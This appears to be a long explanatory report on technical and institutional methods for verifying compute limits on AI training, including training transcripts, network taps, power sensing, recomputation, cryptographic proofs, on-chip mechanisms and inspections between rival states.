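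Most designs start with a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. An operator can therefore give the verifier a hash of its records and keep the records itself. When the verifier later asks for part of the records, the verifier can recompute the hash to check whether anyone has changed them. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The operator commits to everything as the work happens, and the verifier later checks a random sample.

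### Shavit's training transcripts

Later designs build on the scheme that Shavit (2023) set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, a chip's built-in software pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It also records a hash of them that the operator can't alter.
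2. The operator keeps a training transcript for every run. This contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to name the transcript that produced those weights.
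5. The operator loads the real transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats randomly chosen segments of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the saved weights.
6. Programs in the cluster then check the transcript against the rules, for instance by adding up the compute or testing what the finished model can do.

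The weights are good evidence because a model has so many of them that two different runs would almost never produce the same values. To hide a violation, an operator would have to invent a transcript of a permitted run that ended in exactly the weights the inspectors found. The copies have to be made at random times, or the operator could load weights from a permitted run just before each one.

Shavit does not prove that faking a transcript is hard. The scheme adapts "proof of learning", a technique for showing who trained a model, and researchers have fooled the original version. A dishonest operator is also better placed to fake a transcript than a thief claiming someone else's model, because it has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the training cost. One remedy is to require every run to start from random weights generated by a known formula, so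 that a long run can't pass as several short ones. Another is to make the operator commit to the data and settings before training, when nobody knows what weights will result. Committing to the data in advance doesn't work directly for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training.

Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a large run within 30 days of its end:

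| Limit on a run | Operator with 100,000 H100s | 10 million H100s worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

These numbers apply to runs of at least twice the limit, because weights copied before a run reaches the limit aren't evidence of a violation. With chips three times as fast, the number of chips to inspect worldwide under the lower limit rises to about 232,000. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

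The calculation assumes that every chip records its weights. Shavit concedes that many older chips lack the necessary security features, and that some chips would need an exemption because they run climate models or do other work unrelated to AI. The guarantee then covers only the chips the operator lets the verifier monitor.

### How many checks are enough?

If a fraction f of the segments break the rules and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one violation is

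1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of segments break the rules, 300 random checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one. As with requests for missing chips, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of segments.

What matters is how large a share of the records the violation takes up. Imagine a site with 100,000 H100s that hides one forbidden run among a year of false records, with every record covering the same amount of chip time:

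| Hidden run | Share of the site's year | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9% | 37 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.79% | about 380 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.079% | about 3,800 |

If a check recognises a false record only half the time, the verifier needs to check twice as many records. It also has to choose the sample in a way the operator can't predict, after the operator has committed to the records. To catch a 29-day run in time, it would need a new sample every few days.

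Repeating segments of a training run takes a lot of compute if the segments are long. If a run on 10,000 H100s saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, repeating 300 of the segments between checkpoints would occupy a trusted cluster of 200 H100s for about 104 days. With a checkpoint every ten seconds, it would take less than two days, but the operator would have to store 8,640 checkpoints a day, each of which may take up terabytes. The operator could instead record a hash every ten seconds, save the full weights every ten minutes and regenerate the rest on request, but only if it can repeat its own training exactly.

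Measured overheads are still high. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that commits to intermediate results while it fine-tunes a model (trains a finished model further) and later repeats sampled parts in trusted hardware. It added an overhead of 11–36% to training. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stored 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Shavit expected operators to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%.

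### Monitoring the cables instead of the chips

Newer designs avoid changing the chips by recording the traffic that enters and leaves them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such a system for two rival states. Its main component is a network tap, a device on a data centre's cables that records or fingerprints the traffic. The paper is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system.

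1. An optical splitter copies the light in the cable that connects a group of chips to the outside. The tap, which runs no software, computes hashes of everything that passes.
2. The hashes leave through another splitter, so the operator and the verifier receive the same ones. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap isn't sending out anything else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
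4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random.
5. The operator takes the matching traffic to a sealed room inside the data centre. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have a small cluster there.
6. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the rules. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

Shavit's scheme needs one cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely ever to have one, because a saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's design, the two sides need to trust only simple parts that both can inspect, such as glass fibres. They don't need to trust the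 fast chips that repeat the work, because those chips receive the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer and can produce a matching answer only by doing the computation.

If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or something may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with one another, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.

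Taps are an established technology. For example, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic. But Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that computes hashes with the minimal hardware this design needs. The target cost of a complete system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, and the requests and answers are small. A training run may use thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data. For training, the verifier can either treat the whole cluster as one unit, which leaves the internal traffic unmonitored, or put taps on the internal cables. The engineering company Amodo Design is still studying whether simple splitters work at those cables' speeds.

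Checking declared jobs doesn't rule out undeclared ones, so the verifier also has to account for all the chip time. For cloud customers, Avellar and Grunewald give the formula

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

The provider adds up the jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed. The earlier figure of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a customer's 50-day rental corresponds to 40% utilisation. Utilisation is the easiest number to get wrong or to falsify. If an operator reports 30% when the true figure is 40%, a quarter of the work goes unreported. Repeating a sample of jobs would show how much chip time they need, making such a gap easier to notice.

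### Telling training from inference

Training usually differs from inference in power use, memory use and network traffic because it also calculates errors and changes the weights. Software can learn to recognise these differences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when an operator disguises the job.

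Even 95% accuracy would produce many errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared training, and the software correctly classifies 95% of those jobs and 95% of the rest. It would flag 190 of the 200, but also 490 of the other 9,800, so 72% of the flags would be wrong.

Another approach is to compare a chip's behaviour with what its operator has declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current supplied to a GPU for 23.4 hours while it was training, running inference or idle. The sensor was a coil outside the chip, so measuring doesn't require the operator's cooperation. The monitor learns the pattern of current for the declared work and raises an alarm when the current doesn't fit, so it needs no examples of cheating.

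It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of honest work. If the episodes were independent, this result would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.6%. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if 10,000 chips each had one every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 27,000 a day. A hidden training run would occupy many chips at once, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate groups of them.

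The monitor depends on complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was actually idle. This failure is fairly safe because nobody could overlook it.

It is easier to identify the kind of work chips did than to measure how much of it they did. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that an operator could hide computation equal to at least 41% of the declared capacity from a power meter by matching the expected energy use. They calculate that this could fall to 5.9% under strict conditions that include repeating the declared work.

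Recomputation offers the best evidence that chips are running inference rather than training, because inference leaves the weights unchanged. If a random sample of the declared answers matches the approved model's output, and the declared jobs account for nearly all the chip time, little capacity is left for training. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it can look like inference, but it must change the weights at some point. Either the chips receive new weights through the tapped cable, or they calculate the changes themselves and later answers no longer match the declared model's output.

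### Why honest results may not match

The way computers round numbers complicates recomputation. If a machine that keeps four significant digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it gets 1,000, because it rounds each sum back down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 1,001. AI chips also round after each addition, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests they process together (the batch size).

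*Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of document-retrieval systems, measured this effect. Repeating the same run gave identical results, but changing the batch size shifted them by about 10^−7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−4 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. In one compressed 8-bit format, the other inputs in the batch changed a result by up to 0.03. In a language model, even a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

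The verifier could accept results that are close enough, as Shavit's scheme does. But an operator could then hide small deliberate changes among the rounding errors. Cankaya (2026) warns in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that this tolerance could conceal messages, modified software or extra requests in a batch.

Cankaya also found that most of the apparent randomness can be reproduced. A verifier can reproduce an answer to the last bit if it knows the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work between chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes during normal inference, and recording it takes a single number. The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip, because software can imitate the rounding of several Nvidia chips. The rounding errors are also useful evidence, because if the operator misreported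 its hardware or software, the verifier's recomputation would probably produce different ones.

The imitation software is a proof of concept, which Cankaya demonstrated on a model with 4 billion parameters and has not optimised for speed. Operators also have to avoid some operations whose order varies from run to run. The demonstration covers only inference. Training adds communication between thousands of chips, so an operator would also have to fix or record the order of the calculations involved.

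### Idle time and hidden connections

An idle chip produces nothing to recompute. If a site with 100,000 H100s claimed that its chips were idle 20% of the time, 175 million chip-hours a year would be unverified, enough for two and a half runs of 10^26 FLOP. The simplest solution is to switch idle chips off, which a current sensor can confirm. But operators keep some idle chips on so that they can respond quickly when demand rises.

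*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes timed challenges for chips that stay on. The verifier sends a large matrix multiplication and measures how long the answer takes. A chip that is secretly busy should answer late, and handing the problem to a slower or more distant computer would also cause a delay. The verifier can check the answer with much less work than the chip needed to produce it. Other puzzles have steps that a chip must carry out in order, which helps to show whether it worked without interruption. Each challenge only covers the period in which it runs, so the verifier has to send them often and at random times, using electricity that the operator pays for.

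A hidden job also needs memory for its model, so Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and then requesting unpredictable pieces of it. The machine's own memory can respond in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. A daily 30-minute test would use about 2% of the chips' time. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network.

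Taps and memory tests both fail if data can travel through a side channel, an unintended path for information such as radio waves, sound or signals in a power cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that the verifier only needs to keep total leakage to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But a 1,000-word answer would take about ten seconds, so the limit hinders hidden training across several sites much more than occasional hidden inference.

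MIRI estimates that the materials for these defences would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. The estimate comes from three weeks of desk research and assumes a guarded building with unannounced inspections. Nobody has yet tested the complete set of defences against people trying to defeat it.

The operator has a stricter requirement for the sealed room, where the verifier's computers handle the operator's secret data. Cankaya notes that even a few leaked bits could matter there. A verifier's computer could leak one bit through a deliberate error, so the two sides would have to agree on how many errors are acceptable. The room may hold as few as three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than the whole data centre.

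### What cryptographic proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. It is a mathematical certificate that a stated computation produced a stated result, and it keeps chosen inputs, such as the weights, secret. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the computation or trusting the operator's chips. Checking usually takes a few seconds or less, but producing the proof takes far longer.

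| System | What it proves | Model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | A small image model | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | One 512-token test of a finished model | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

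VeriLoRA's developers report that a proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, they measured a slowdown of 5,000 to 11,100 times. The company Attestable claims to have a much faster system, which proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, but it published this in a blog post without peer review. The developers used different hardware and settings, so these times aren't directly comparable.

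Proving every step of a frontier training run is therefore infeasible. At a 1,000-fold slowdown, proving a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the world's estimated 20 million H100-equivalents for nearly five months, and at a 10,000-fold slowdown it would occupy them for about four years.

Proving only a random sample of inference requests takes much less computation than proving them all. At zkLLM's speed, 300 proofs would take one GPU about 67 hours. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. A hundred additional GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and if none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 GPUs for the same result, or 0.5% of the fleet. This assumes that the computation per proof keeps growing only with the square root of the model's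 size, as it did in tests on much smaller models.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how a finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses test inputs, and the proof shows whether the model achieves the claimed result. Because the proof doesn't cover the training steps, the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long training took, but it also can't show whether training stayed under a compute limit.

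*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training can hide the data and weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Xia and colleagues add that a developer can choose weights that make a seemingly large model do the work of a much smaller one and still produce a valid proof. A proof also covers only the declared job, so the verifier would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

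### Mechanisms inside the chip

Much of this equipment would be unnecessary if chips could reliably report their own activity. Three kinds of mechanism could make this possible, and they are at very different stages of development.

| Mechanism | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Commercial chips that sign statements about their identity and software | Trustworthy reports on the workload itself |
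| Expiring licences | Counters for operations on the H100; detailed designs for locks | A working prototype that stops an AI chip |
| Guarantee processor | Certified security modules for other purposes; open designs for secure processors | The processor and enclosure built around an AI chip |

**Attestation** is a chip's signed statement about itself. Cloud customers can already use it to check that a chip is genuine and running approved software before they send it confidential data. The statement doesn't normally show whether a job was training or how many operations it took. To provide that information, the approved software would have to record the workload and include the record in the signed statement. The chip would also have to reject older software that lacks the recording function.

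Companies have used chip software to enforce rules before. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming chips designed to mine cryptocurrency slowly. It soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by the following year miners had found a way to bypass the limit completely. Buyers faced no inspections and no legal penalty for using the chips at full speed.

**Expiring licences** would make a chip stop or slow down unless it regularly received a new signed licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks on each chip subtract from a usage allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. A simpler version would adapt the H100's existing counters, but these were designed for finding software faults, not for resisting tampering.

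A licence for 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days at the useful rate assumed earlier. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips would need ten rounds of licences, so the issuer would have nine chances to stop it after it began. But a chip serving customers would use up its allowance just as quickly, so the issuer would need other evidence to decide which licences to renew. A customer abroad would also depend on the issuer's government for permission to keep operating.

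**A guarantee processor** would be a second chip that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes sealing both chips in a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor would check the AI chip's data and instructions against the agreed rules and sign statements about the results. It could also block work that breaks them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger deletion of the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

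*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what such a processor would need, including a reliable clock, enough speed to carry out the checks, and a way to confirm that updates are genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published how much performance would be lost by passing all of an AI chip's data through another processor. The design is easier to protect than thousands of separate locks, but breaking the one processor would defeat it.

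These mechanisms would also take years to deploy. According to an estimate in the same review, chip firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it. If the work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Whose chips can a verifier trust?

Commercial attestation may be good enough for a regulator checking a company under domestic law. The company could try to forge a chip's statements, but it would need specialists and equipment, and every employee involved could later testify that it had cheated on purpose. The regulator can also inspect the chips. Suppose the company has tampered with 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, and an inspector who examines a tampered chip recognises the damage half the time. An inspector who examined ten random chips would have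 a 40% chance of catching the company. In the earlier example of a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover, a 7% chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating.

A state that owns the chips can study them for years in its own laboratories, and it can afford to destroy a few hundred while learning to defeat their security. Shavit notes that hardware-security experts generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to undermine a chip's attestation. The scheme therefore includes physical inspections, which may reveal the damage that most such attacks leave. But a state can refuse those inspections or keep the damaged chips somewhere else.

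The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker. An American verifier could not rely on reports from a Huawei chip in a Chinese state project, because Huawei might have helped the state to falsify them. China has already raised doubts about the security of Nvidia's chips. Publishing a chip's design would let both sides look for deliberate weaknesses, but they would still have to establish that the factory built the chip as designed.

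A regulator can face the same difficulty even when no state is running a covert project. An official in Brussels who checks a French company's Nvidia chips has to trust Nvidia, but an American manufacturer has little reason to help a French company cheat. If the company being checked were American and had its government's support, the same signed statement would be weaker evidence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that security against states should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, since no chip can be tamper-proof. This would help only if inspectors could examine the chips regularly. Cankaya's design relies on continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cables and everyone who enters, because no seal available today is certain to withstand a state with unknown capabilities.

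## How could rival states check each other?

When two rival governments agree to limit AI, each side's domestic developers are possible covert actors to the other. The US government can demand records from a company in California, but the Chinese government learns only what the US government passes on. The reverse holds for a company in Hangzhou. Each government also has a reason to be lenient with its own companies, or even to help them cheat, because its country would share in the benefits of a breakthrough they made. So neither government has much reason to trust a clean report from the other's regulator unless it can check the report. Today's domestic reports would be hard for a foreign government to check, because much of what they contain is confidential.

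The trailing state needs these checks as much as the leading state does. Gan estimates that a pause would stay worthwhile for 18.9 months, assuming the trailing state always has twelve months to discover and respond to cheating by the leading state. If growing compute shortens that time too, the agreement may stop working sooner.

### Checking the other side's regulator

Brazil and Argentina, which had long suspected each other of seeking nuclear weapons, founded a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. Each country also keeps its own national controls, and the IAEA makes separate checks. Brazil and Argentina had an easier task than the United States and China would, because both had elected civilian governments by then and had already visited each other's sensitive plants.

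An AI agreement could copy the arrangement. Suppose a national regulator inspects 1,000 data centres and falsifies its findings at 20 of them. Foreign inspectors who repeat 150 of the inspections, chosen at random, have about a 96% chance of visiting at least one of the 20. The regulator would have to hand over all its findings first, so that it couldn't correct them after learning which sites the inspectors had picked. The inspectors would also have to recognise the false findings, and they would never visit a site that the regulator had left off the list.

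### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI work. Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify compliance on its own. The right-hand column below applies the weaknesses they list to the case where a state helps its companies cheat.

| Layer | Evidence it would give | Effect of state help for the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what the chips did | Unreliable if the state controls the supplier or can alter the chips |
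| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Still useful if both sides have vetted the taps and can guard them |
| Sensors such as power meters, with recomputation | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for all the chips' time | Still useful, but also needs a secure cluster for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything the staff know | Weak unless staff can safely reach someone outside the state |
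| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Weak if the state coaches or threatens staff |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Survives, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

A government can weaken several layers of verification with one decision. Six independent layers that each missed half of all violations would together miss only one in 64. But if a government refused entry to foreign inspectors and silenced its staff, the other side might have only intelligence left, and would then miss half.

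A refusal would at least be visible. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat it as a violation, or as grounds to presume that the state has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore do better to cooperate at its declared sites and run the forbidden project somewhere else. The taps and sensors would then record only permitted work, and the other side would have to find the second site through intelligence, informants and chip accounting.

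The layers also differ in how soon they could be ready. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but a hostile state can suppress both. The three technical layers would be harder for such a state to defeat, but Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could get around them until researchers solve many problems, including how to detect code written to defeat recomputation and how to build tamper-proof enclosures for servers. National intelligence is the only one of the six layers that is available now and doesn't need the other state's consent.

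### What could be ready in five years?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about the timetable. It considers which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
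| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States could move the fourth row, which covers limits on training, from "no" to "yes" by installing special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and building another data centre that both sides had verified. There they could analyse each other's evidence without revealing secrets.

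Harack and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard. They assume that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do, that militaries and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. Their optimism about data centres therefore doesn't depend on favourable technical trends, but it does depend on the serious effort, and designs for such hardware are still mostly prototypes and drafts.

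If that effort began at the end of 2026, the five years would end in late 2031. This would be early enough for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan describes. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Late 2031 would be far too late for a government that wanted a pause in 2027.

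A government in a hurry could use a cruder method. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all chips are in monitored buildings, cutting the power to a building reliably stops whatever is running there. Inspectors can check that a machine is off much more easily than they can check what it is computing. But cutting the power also stops every permitted use of the chips, and the inspected state controls the building and can turn the power back on. Inspectors who stayed on site would notice but couldn't prevent it.

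### How low should the limit be?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on inspectors who stay with the chips, at least until better technology exists. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one would gather chips into monitored sites.

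The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that ran the agreement. Each would also keep its own intelligence effort, so neither would have to rely on the other's regulator or on a joint inspectorate. Scher and colleagues reject a system in which states volunteer their chips, because each country would assume that the other was hiding some.

Other proposals set higher limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues in *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would ban it above 10^25. At the useful rate assumed earlier, the limits make very different demands on a verifier:

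| Proposal | Ban on training above | H100s that could reach it in a year | Chip time to confirm at a site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 21% |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 99.2% |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 99.92% |

The last column shows the share of a year's chip time that the verifier must confirm to rule out a forbidden run. Under the highest limit, inspectors could leave most of the site's work unexamined, and a hidden site would have to be very large to exceed the limit. Under the lowest limit, a few racks of chips in an ordinary building could be enough for a forbidden run, and so could a very small share of a large site's chip time left unaccounted for.

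Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, would also require licences for training above 10^25 FLOP, so verifiers would have to look for smaller runs too. But an unlicensed run of 10^25 FLOP would be a less serious breach than one of 10^27, and a government might tolerate more uncertainty about it.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The limit is below the compute used to train some existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they estimate took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much compute.

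The limit of 16 H100s supports some of the draft's rules better than others. A cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, although Rahman's simulation suggests that two linked sites could do it in about two years. A run needs approval at 10^22 FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in 18 days. The draft also bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, which the cluster would reach in six months. An owner could therefore break both the approval rule and the ban on further training without having to register the chips.

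The limit would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the compute needed to reach a given level of capability drops by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over capability, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. A single discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore restricts AI research as well as training, even though research is harder to monitor than chips.

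### Rights of entry

Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which one state can demand to see a suspicious site in another at short notice. Both have precedents between rival states.

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for more than a decade, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah. Both sides could check what left the gates without seeing everything inside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes detectors that inspectors used under the same treaty to tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions. It argues that AI has no equivalent measurement to show in advance that a system will cause harm. A rule on compute, unlike a rule on what a model may be able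 to do, avoids part of this difficulty because chips and electricity are physical quantities.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host can negotiate over what inspectors see, but must give them some access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. In the convention's first 25 years, no member used this right. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may face a similar demand in return.

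An operator with 108 hours' warning could delete the weights and logs of a forbidden model, but it would struggle to remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment without anyone noticing. Challenge inspections are therefore better at showing that a hidden data centre exists than at showing what it computed. An agreement could make undeclared chips a violation in themselves, so inspectors wouldn't need to prove what the chips had computed.

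A yearly quota would make such demands more routine and less of an accusation. It would also force each side to choose its targets carefully, which would limit attempts to use the demands to uncover military secrets.

### Military computing and spying

Governments will probably want to keep inspectors away from chips that serve their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The lower a treaty's compute limit, the more an exemption for these chips would matter. At the useful rate assumed here, an exempt site with 10,000 H100s would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP but less than three days to reach 10^24. A treaty with a high limit could therefore exempt a fixed number of military chips and still prevent the largest runs, but one with a limit as low as Scher and colleagues propose could exempt hardly any.

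The military could accept taps and sensors that reveal nothing about the content of its work, but it would have to trust that they don't. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can count chips without walking past a command centre. This wouldn't help with drones and other weapons that carry their own chips. Harack and colleagues think detailed rules for such weapons would be extremely difficult to verify, partly because no army wants an enemy to examine its weapons.

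Inspections of civilian companies can also expose secrets. An inspector might learn how a company trains its models, or find a weakness that a spy could later use to copy the weights. Even a complete list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. The side with the better models has more to lose from a leak, so it may resist inspections even if it intends to comply.

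The jointly verified data centre would reduce this risk, because software could analyse the secret material and release only an agreed result. But any flaw in it could be very damaging, because a state can't recover weights that a rival has copied, whereas an inspector who misses a violation may find it on the next visit.

### Whose hardware?

The two sides also have to trust the equipment that produces the evidence. So far the best-known doubts have been China's, about American chips. That could change as Chinese companies turn to domestic suppliers, because the other country can rely less on chip data as each country uses more of its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips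 they can buy under licence, while they built their own supply.

Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with the published design, but list this as an unsolved research problem. If a scan showed a chip was insecure, the owner might have to replace it, and replacing millions would take years. Taps and sensors are more practical for two countries that buy from different makers, because they could be added to existing chips.

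Researchers disagree about how much shared equipment rivals would need. Harack and colleagues want a jointly verified data centre, and Baker and colleagues expect the sensor layer to need separate trusted clusters. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid processors that both sides must trust, but someone still has to analyse their recordings of a cluster's traffic. Each rival could bring its own computers for that, as in Cankaya's later design.

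### Are such agreements impossible or unwanted?

One objection is that nobody could prove that a rival has no hidden chips. Scher and colleagues partly concede this, warning that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project succeeding under the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and racing. They propose combining many imperfect methods and acting soon, because the problem gets worse as more chips spread. They doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, but think this could change as governments take AI more seriously.

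A state could also cheat openly by withdrawing. Because the draft agreement leaves chips and factories in place, that state could start a large run almost at once. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the supply chain, after which a state that withdrew might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because people would lose the use of existing AI. They rely instead on the other states' willingness to respond quickly.

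Many governments may not want such an agreement even if they could verify it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Bessent argues that keeping that lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China might instead object that a pause like the one Gan models would preserve the American lead while it lasted.

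The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is the danger of a race. In Gan's example, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a mutual pause of twelve months lowers this to 27%. If the leader pauses alone for twelve months, the risk is almost as low, at 29%, but the leader can't pause much longer without losing its lead. A mutual pause can last longer, and 24 months of it lowers the risk to 7%.

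Those numbers are based on a scenario and on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can end the danger everywhere. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%. The case for a pause would then depend on what the two countries did afterwards, such as sharing their safety research.

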